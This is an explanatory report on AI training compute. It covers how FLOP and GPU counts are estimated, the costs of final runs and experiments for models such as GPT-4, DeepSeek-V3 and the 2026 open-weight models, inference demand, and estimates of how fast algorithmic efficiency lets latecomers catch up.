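# Compute and competition in AI development: what latecomers change by buying GPUs

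## What is compute, and how is it measured?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. It is one of three technical inputs to a model, alongside data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data and code are easy to copy and share, while a chip is a physical object that one user can have and another can't. The compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of 350 million over the thirteen years to early 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues).

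A company with no well-known researchers and no competitive model can still buy GPUs, the type of chip used to train most AI models. Several latecomers have done so on a huge scale, including xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI), Meta and some of the Gulf states. Working out how much compute such a buyer gets takes a few units and some arithmetic, as well as the number of chips.

### From one chip to a cluster

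The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are built from very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters the network as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the computer uses the parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next token. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens, adjusting the parameters slightly each time to improve the predictions. Each calculation is simple, but there are an enormous number of them, and many can run at the same time, which suits chips descended from graphics processors. Nvidia makes most of these chips, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job.

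A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measure an amount of work, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At a realistic pace, a training run the size of the one usually attributed to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would take a single H100 about 1,600 years.

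Developers divide the work of training a model among thousands of chips. Each chip handles part of the training data or part of the model, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin. A cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one training run. If the network is slow, expensive chips sit idle until the results arrive. Memory causes a similar delay inside each chip, because the processor has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and memory speeds have improved more slowly than processing speeds.

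For these reasons, no large training run comes close to the speed on the data sheet. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research institute fills gaps in its database of AI models, puts it at around 30–50% for large runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15–35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones, because much of the time is spent generating the attempts.

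A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts of electricity at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The rest of the server, the network switches, the cooling and electrical losses add to this. Epoch AI estimates that for Nvidia's GB200 systems, a whole site's peak draw is about 2.44 times that of the GPUs alone. At that ratio, 10,000 chips that draw 10 megawatts themselves need a site with about 24 megawatts.

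Chips need to sit close together to communicate quickly, so Nvidia packs 72 of them into a cabinet a little over two metres tall, which uses more than 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives 10 kilowatts as a common figure for a cabinet in a data centre that does other work. Fans and air conditioning can't remove ten times the heat from the same space, so these machines need liquid running through metal plates on the chips. A buyer can't install them in an ordinary server room, and can't run them at all until it has a power supply.

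### Two ways to estimate training compute

The simplest unit of use is the GPU-hour, one chip working for one hour. Customers who rent chips typically pay by the GPU-hour. But a new chip gets far more done in an hour than an old one, so researchers comparing models across years use FLOP instead, which they calculate in one of two standard ways.

One method starts from the design of the model. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forwards costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training must then work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one: at each layer the chip has to compute the correction to that layer's own parameters and also the error to pass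 back to the layer before, and each of those takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. Two plus four makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. A model with 300 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP (31 followed by 24 zeros). A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need a sixth as much compute as the first model on the same data, despite being more than three times the size.

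The other method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A buyer who runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation would use 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In GPU-hours, a cruder unit, that is 21.6 million. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for their own estimates. At those prices, the run would cost about $32 million to $65 million.

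Epoch AI does the same calculation for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. Training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 10,000 H100s would do that in about 34 minutes. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs.

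The imaginary buyer's run would use more compute than GPT-4's, which is usually estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The buyer's figure is fairly solid, since changing the assumed utilisation from 40% to 30% or 50% gives 2.3 or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the GPT-4 estimate. The GPT-4 figure is much less certain. Epoch AI based it on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the run, and gives it its lowest confidence grade, "Speculative", which allows for an error of up to about 31 times in either direction. It seems fair to say that 10,000 H100s can do a GPT-4-sized run in about three months, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that the buyer would use 50% more compute than GPT-4.

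Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when the details are available, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. For many commercial models, it lacks the details for either method. It can then estimate compute from test scores by fitting a curve to models whose compute is known. This works well only between models with similar training methods, and it assumes the link between compute and ability that one might want to test.

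### Experiments, final runs and everyone else's questions

The sums above all describe the final training run, the single run that produces a released model. A model's "training compute" usually means the compute used in this run. Developers also use compute beforehand to test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Afterward, they need chips for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks.

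Experiments use most of the research budget. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of their final runs. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Experiments also tend to waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

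With those caveats, if the imaginary buyer's final run costs $32–65 million and it needs experiments in the same proportion as OpenAI did, its whole programme costs roughly $340–675 million. A latecomer may be able to skip some experiments by learning from what the leaders have tried, which is one reason to think that following is cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the three companies they studied and found the evidence inconclusive.

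The final training run can also be a misleading measure of the total compute a developer used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably took more to develop once experiments are included.

Inference uses the same chips as training. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but popular services answer a great many. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it that year, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. A latecomer whose model becomes popular will have to move chips from research to serving users, or buy more.

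A developer doesn't have to buy its chips outright. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most successful developers in the field, rent virtually all of their compute capacity from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Companies that own chips may also not use all of them for their own AI development. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can't use a large portion of Google's chips, because Google rents them to other firms or needs them for its other services. SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI reported in September 2026, so some of the chips that a latecomer bought are now used by the companies it was trying to catch.

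### Why the headline number misleads

A count such as "100,000 GPUs" is not enough to work out a fleet's computing power, because some GPU models are faster than others. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Their combined peak speed was around 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than that of the 10,000 H100s in the example. Analysts therefore convert fleets to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

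Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving their length roughly doubles a chip's speed. A company can therefore make the same machine look about twice as fast by quoting its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed. The speeds of two clusters can be compared only if both figures use the same number format.

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic and leave out memory and networking, which often limit chips' performance. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore differ substantially in how many users they can serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference that takes memory and networking into account. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

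Announced chip counts can overstate the compute a company has, whichever conversion is used. Announcements describe plans, which may be scaled back. The developer Crusoe, for example, cut its Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Chips that are delivered may lack electricity or sit idle between experiments. Companies rarely publish the more useful information, which is how many chips are running, what they are running, and at what utilisation.

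A leading developer is one whose models are at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached. In 2026 that mainly means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A non-leading actor is any developer, company or state whose models trail the frontier, however many chips it has. Epoch AI believes that the five developers with the most compute in 2025–2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, but Meta and SpaceXAI built up their chip fleets while their models trailed those of the other three.

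A non-leading actor first needs to know how much hardware a capable model requires and whether that amount is falling. It also needs to know what earlier buyers got for their money, in better models or in anything else. Governments have a different interest in the same purchases. Large clusters are hard to hide, chips can be counted, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones, so Heim and colleagues think states could use compute to see who is building powerful AI and perhaps to limit it. The third question is how far states can do so in practice.

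## How much hardware does it take to train a capable model?

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 GPUs in less than two months. OpenAI probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 GPUs for at least three months to train GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. How much hardware a developer needs depends on the model's design, how close to the frontier the developer wants to be, and whether the count covers only the final training run.

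### Four training runs

The table shows only final training runs. A "d" marks a figure the developer disclosed, an "e" an outside estimate, and a "c" a calculation from figures of either kind. The calculations assume 30–50% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, except for DeepSeek-V3, for which better information exists.

| Model | Chips | GPU-hours | Training FLOP | Duration | Cost of final run |
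|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 25,000 A100s (e) | 37–62 million (c) | 2 × 10^25 (e) | 62–103 days (c) | $50–100 million (e) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | H100s (d) | 30.84 million (d) | 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 (c) | – | $62 million (c) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s (d) | 2.788 million (d) | 3.3 × 10^24 (c) | 57 days (c) | $5.576 million (d) |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 40,000–100,000 H100s (e) | 185 million (c) | 2.0–3.3 × 10^26 (c) | 90–165 days (e) | $370 million (c) |

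The GPT-4 cost range comes from *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, and is no more certain than the rest of what outsiders know about that run. Epoch AI based its GPT-4.5 figures on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate of the cluster there. The table uses the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, about 63,000 chips for 122 days. Across the full ranges, the run could have taken from 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours.

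OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts, token counts or training compute for their flagship models, so every figure for their recent models is an estimate. Most detailed disclosures come from developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out within months of each other, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance comparable or worse, although Meta used eleven times as many GPU-hours on better-connected chips. Most of the gap in GPU-hours comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. The ratio of 405 to 37 is 10.9, very close to the ratio of the GPU-hours.

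### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to estimate its compute from the model's design and then compare the result with the hardware. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the usual six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for this main phase of training, called pre-training, or about 9.6 billion seconds of chip time. Dividing the FLOP by the seconds gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The H800 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so the utilisation is about 35%, which is ordinary for a large run. A figure of 80% would have been good reason to suspect that DeepSeek had left out some of the hours.

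But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's theoretical peak speed is higher. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit training on the H800, which would put utilisation at 23%. Under the rule of thumb that halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, it would be 17%. The amount of work done is the same in all three cases, and only the assumed peak differs.

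The duration is also consistent. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which 2,048 chips supply in 3.7 days, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days if the whole cluster ran without a break.

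*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar answer with general formulas for training compute, which predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers agree with one another and that the run didn't require implausibly high efficiency. They can't prove that DeepSeek reported its tokens and hours honestly, since both checks start from numbers that DeepSeek supplied.

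### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million GPU-hours used for V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and got $5.576 million. The company trained V3 on its own cluster, so this figure estimates what renting the GPUs would have cost, not what DeepSeek paid.

According to the technical report, the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Renting 2,048 GPUs at $2 an hour for a year would cost about $36 million, more than six times that sum, and a developer that owns its cluster pays for it all year regardless of how much it uses the chips.

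The figure of 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training is also misleadingly small. DeepSeek trained V3 to reason partly by distillation, using the outputs of a model from its R1 series, and the figure excludes the compute used to train that model.

V3's training also went unusually smoothly. DeepSeek had no irrecoverable failures and never had to roll back to an earlier saved copy of the model and train again from there. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the next generation, describes notable instability during training, with sudden jumps in the model's error rate that kept coming back after rollbacks. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays reports from insiders that the company had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its work to different chips. The time and compute lost to such failures before a successful run aren't included in its GPU-hours.

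The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 can reasonably be compared with the $50–100 million estimated for GPT-4, since both describe a final run, and on that basis V3 was much cheaper. Comparing it with a leading developer's yearly spending is misleading. OpenAI spent about 900 times as much on research and development compute in 2024, but that paid for several models and all the experiments behind them. If DeepSeek's final run took up the same share of its research compute as the final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did (roughly 10–23%), the full compute bill for V3 would be $25–58 million. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the real share, but several times $5.6 million seems a much safer guess for the full bill than $5.6 million.

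### The models of 2026

Developers of newer open-weight models tend to publish the model's size and the number of training tokens, which is enough to estimate the compute. DeepSeek-V3's training pace then gives a rough estimate of the chip time. In the next table, the parameter and token counts are the developers' own figures, except for Kimi K3's token range, and the columns to their right are calculated.

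| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | H800-hours at V3's pace | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 (MiniMax) | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | $3.9 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
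| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 5.5 million | $11 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million | $16 million |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 104.2 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0–2.1 × 10^25 | 7.9–16.7 million | $16–33 million |

The developers' figures come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and DeepSeek's report on V4. *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, gives the model's active parameters but not its token count. For that model, the table therefore uses a range, from the 15.5 trillion tokens reported for its predecessor in *Kimi K2* (2025) to the number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

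These figures are rough and leave out most post-training. The formula also ignores the arithmetic a model does when it compares tokens with one another, which grows as texts get longer, and DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of up to a million tokens. V4's stability problems added training time as well. One of DeepSeek's two remedies slows training by about 20% while it is switched on, but the company uses it only after a failure and says it adds almost no time overall.

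Information about the hardware is scarcer than it was for V3. The V4 report's introduction has no cost table like V3's, and its description of the training set-up covers batch sizes and learning rates but not the number of chips. Fortune (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4. The technical report describes a narrower use of them, in which DeepSeek tested one component on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. That component overlaps communication between chips with calculation. Z.ai lists seven makes of Chinese chip to which it adapted GLM-5, but the list doesn't show which chips it used for training. Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second supplier it doesn't name, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*.

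Even allowing generously for error, the final training run of a strong open-weight model in 2026 seems to take about 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The largest estimate in the table is about as much compute as GPT-4's run used three years earlier. These models are far more capable than GPT-4 because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. It based total spending on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs of the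 models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, cost about $500 million.

The estimate could be off because the documents date from September 2024, which means their figures for the last quarter were projections. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divides "training" from "research", either. Even so, the final runs would have to be several times larger than Epoch AI estimates to outweigh everything else.

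The two Chinese developers in Denain and Wu's comparison had smaller budgets. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, including around $32 million (23%) on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, including around $27 million on final runs. Z.ai's total is probably higher, because the disclosed figure covers fees to outside compute providers but not the hardware Z.ai owns. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's share for final runs to about 12%. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could subtract the video models' final runs but not the experiments behind them.

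A cluster just big enough for the final training run is too small, or at least the run will be delayed, because the buyer also needs the chips for experiments. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H800s, which could pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 33 days. If final runs use a tenth of the company's chip time, the experiments and the final run together would take most of a year.

A developer can spend more on experiments even when its final training runs shrink, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025.

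### What reinforcement learning adds

After pre-training, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out long tasks. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 0.2% of the run's GPU-hours. OpenAI has published little about the extra training for its first reasoning models (o1, o3 and their relatives), so Epoch AI assumed a wide range, between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

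A FLOP of reinforcement learning also takes more chip time than a FLOP of pre-training, because utilisation is lower. Denain and Wu put reinforcement learning utilisation at 5–20% in the main text of their analysis and 1–10% in its appendix. If it is 10%, and pre-training utilisation is 35%, as for V3, then reinforcement learning that uses a tenth of the pre-training FLOP would add 35% to the GPU-hours. At 30% of the pre-training FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would take about as many GPU-hours as pre-training.

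The methods have also become more elaborate. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a similar approach at Moonshot, which built nine teacher models for Kimi K3, covering three domains at three levels of effort, and created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation. A sandbox is a small simulated computer in which the model can run code and use tools without affecting anything outside. The pre-training formula omits all of this work, which is substantial but hard to convert into a FLOP figure.

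### Why serving users can take more chips than training

Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training, so a developer has to serve three tokens for every training token before inference has used as much compute as training. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that means serving about 96 trillion tokens.

But the chips do much less useful work per second when they serve users. A model writes a reply one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory again for each new token. The chip can process a prompt much faster because all of the prompt's tokens are available at once. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports measurements from one server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, an older type of chip. The server read long prompts at about 10,000 tokens per second, but wrote only 89 tokens per second for a single user and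 1,327 per second in total when it answered 64 requests together.

Producing those 1,327 tokens per second takes about 35 trillion FLOP/s across four accelerators, less than 4% of the peak speed of a single H100. Each of the 64 users gets about 21 tokens per second. At that rate, a service with 100,000 people waiting for answers at once would need about 1,560 such servers, or 6,250 accelerators, three times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Newer chips and better software would greatly reduce that number. Still, a final training run lasts a couple of months, while the service needs its chips for as long as people use the model.

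The hardware also needs enough memory to hold the whole model. A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic by using only some of its parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, nearly three times the memory of the AMD server, and users' conversations take up additional memory.

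OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, more than three times what it spent on final training runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the inference spending would rent about 103,000 H100s for the whole year. This figure excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI spent much more on research and development, $5 billion, so serving took more chips than the final runs but fewer than research as a whole.

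Smaller developers can run short of compute even more quickly. Moonshot had enough chips to train Kimi K3, but when it released the model in July 2026, demand was so high that it couldn't serve everyone and had to stop taking new subscriptions.

### Three orders of magnitude

A buyer that only wants to use a good model doesn't need to train one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier, as measured by knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and by user votes on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers.

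Training a model such as MiniMax-M2, MiMo-V2-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash from scratch takes around 2 × 10^24 FLOP. About 2,000 H800s could do the pre-training in four to six weeks, for $3–4 million in rent. Including experiments in the usual proportion, compute would cost roughly $12–42 million in total. The evidence of these models' capability comes mainly from their developers' own tests. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning when given plenty of time to think, but trailed the larger V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

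DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, both near the frontier, each took perhaps 1–2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. 10,000 H800s could do that much computation in one to two and a half months. Renting the GPUs for pre-training would cost $16–33 million, and the whole programme would cost perhaps $70–340 million. The yearly compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai falls within that latter range. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, two months before it released K3, according to Fortune (2026).

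How close these models are to the frontier depends on the test. DeepSeek places V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models on reasoning benchmarks. There is more independent evidence for K3. It came first on WebDev Arena, where users vote on web pages built by models, and fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work done by agents. But K3 scored 23.4% on research-level physics problems, against 32.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot itself ranked K3 below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

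Staying at the frontier means continuing to release models that match or beat everyone else's, so the cost is a yearly budget rather than the price of one training run. OpenAI's $5 billion of research and development compute in 2024 would rent about 285,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour. By 2026 the company had committed to spending around $50 billion on compute of all kinds, about three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity the company has disclosed.

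Much of that capacity serves users, and OpenAI may well be spending more than it needs to. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025 and still had models at the frontier. The minimum is therefore probably lower than OpenAI's budget, but it is likely to be billions of dollars a year, at least ten times what a developer like Z.ai or MiniMax has been spending.

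## Does catching up get cheaper over time?

Matching an existing capability gets cheaper every year. Recent central estimates of the yearly fall in the compute required range from about 3-fold to 20-fold. Matching the leading developers is harder, because they use the same efficiency improvements to train better models.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a given capability needs. It rises when researchers improve the design of the network, the training method or, despite the name, the training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may explain most of the recent gains. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the compute, a developer can save the other two-thirds, or use as much as before to train a model that would have needed three times as much under the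 old method.

Measuring the rate of improvement directly would mean training old designs at modern scales, which developers have little reason to pay for. Researchers instead estimate it from existing models, using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its ability. The simpler approach is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through those points. The alternative is to fit a statistical model that separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

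In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted the text in two standard collections. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI now lists a much wider interval, calculated from updated data and equivalent to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models, so it's best treated as a historical estimate.

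By 2025, models had outgrown many of the individual tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single scale of capability and related a model's place on the scale to its training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Across three generations of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wants the same capability a year later therefore needs only about a sixth of the compute, because the logarithm of compute can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

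The figure of 6× a year is based on only twelve Llama models. Taken separately, the first Llama family gives 5×, the second gives 4×, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range runs from 1×, or no progress, to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Its researcher Aaron Scher fitted trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025 at a dozen levels of ability. The median line fell 16× a year, and a weighted average fell about 60×. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes distilled models from its main estimate, but Scher included them because a follower can learn from any existing model.

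Scher's individual lines range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached a similar level with far less compute, so the difference appears as a week's progress. The line stays very steep without Grok 3. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors in 2025, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. He added that newer models may score well partly because developers train them for the tests. But he agreed that 3× was too low for catching up. For the year to September 2026, Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and Shah expected about a 13-fold fall.

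Estimates from 2026 still differ. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is now 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points to a lower rate. It finds that the price of getting a fixed test score from open-weight models fell about 3× a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, about the same rate as the older training estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6×, citing a study from 2024.

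### A GPT-4-sized run, three years later

GPT-4's training run is usually estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, about 6,500 H100s could finish a run of that size in 90 days. If the compute needed to reach the same capability falls threefold each year, it will be 27 times lower after three years, and 240 H100s could do the job in the same time. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals and others are spreads between estimates from different methods.

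| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | FLOP after three years | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | 7.4 × 10^23 | 240 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1–50× | 9.3 × 10^22 | 30 |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 × 10^22 | 7 |
| MIRI (median line) | 16× | 16–60× | 4.9 × 10^21 | 2 |

The last row is implausible if taken literally. At 60× a year, the top of MIRI's range, the same calculation implies that one H100 could finish the training run in less than three days. Even the two-chip run would use less compute than OpenAI used for ImageGPT in 2020. That is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens, but a model that small can hold little of GPT-4's general knowledge. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho writes that he would be surprised if a distilled model could be a hundred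 times smaller than the model it learned from and keep the same broad set of capabilities.

The extrapolation also magnifies any error in the rate. If the true rate is 8× instead of 16×, the developer needs 13 H100s, eight times as many. Scher's lines cover 29 months at most, and one covers only five weeks, so they're a weak basis for a three-year forecast. Like DeepSeek's figures for V3, they leave out experiments, failed runs and the compute behind any stronger model that the follower learned from.

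Real models support the more modest rates. DeepSeek released V3 about 21 months after GPT-4 and trained it with roughly a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and the original GPT-4 at 126 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the 2025 study's method to current data. A sixfold reduction in 21 months is 2.8× a year, and since V3 is the better model, the rate for matching GPT-4 exactly must have been higher. The 240 H100 figure therefore looks cautious, if the estimate of GPT-4's compute is about right.

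### Why the largest owners stay ahead

Chips improve, as do algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two in a simple model of what a dollar of training buys. The price of hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and the algorithms determine the performance those operations achieve. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

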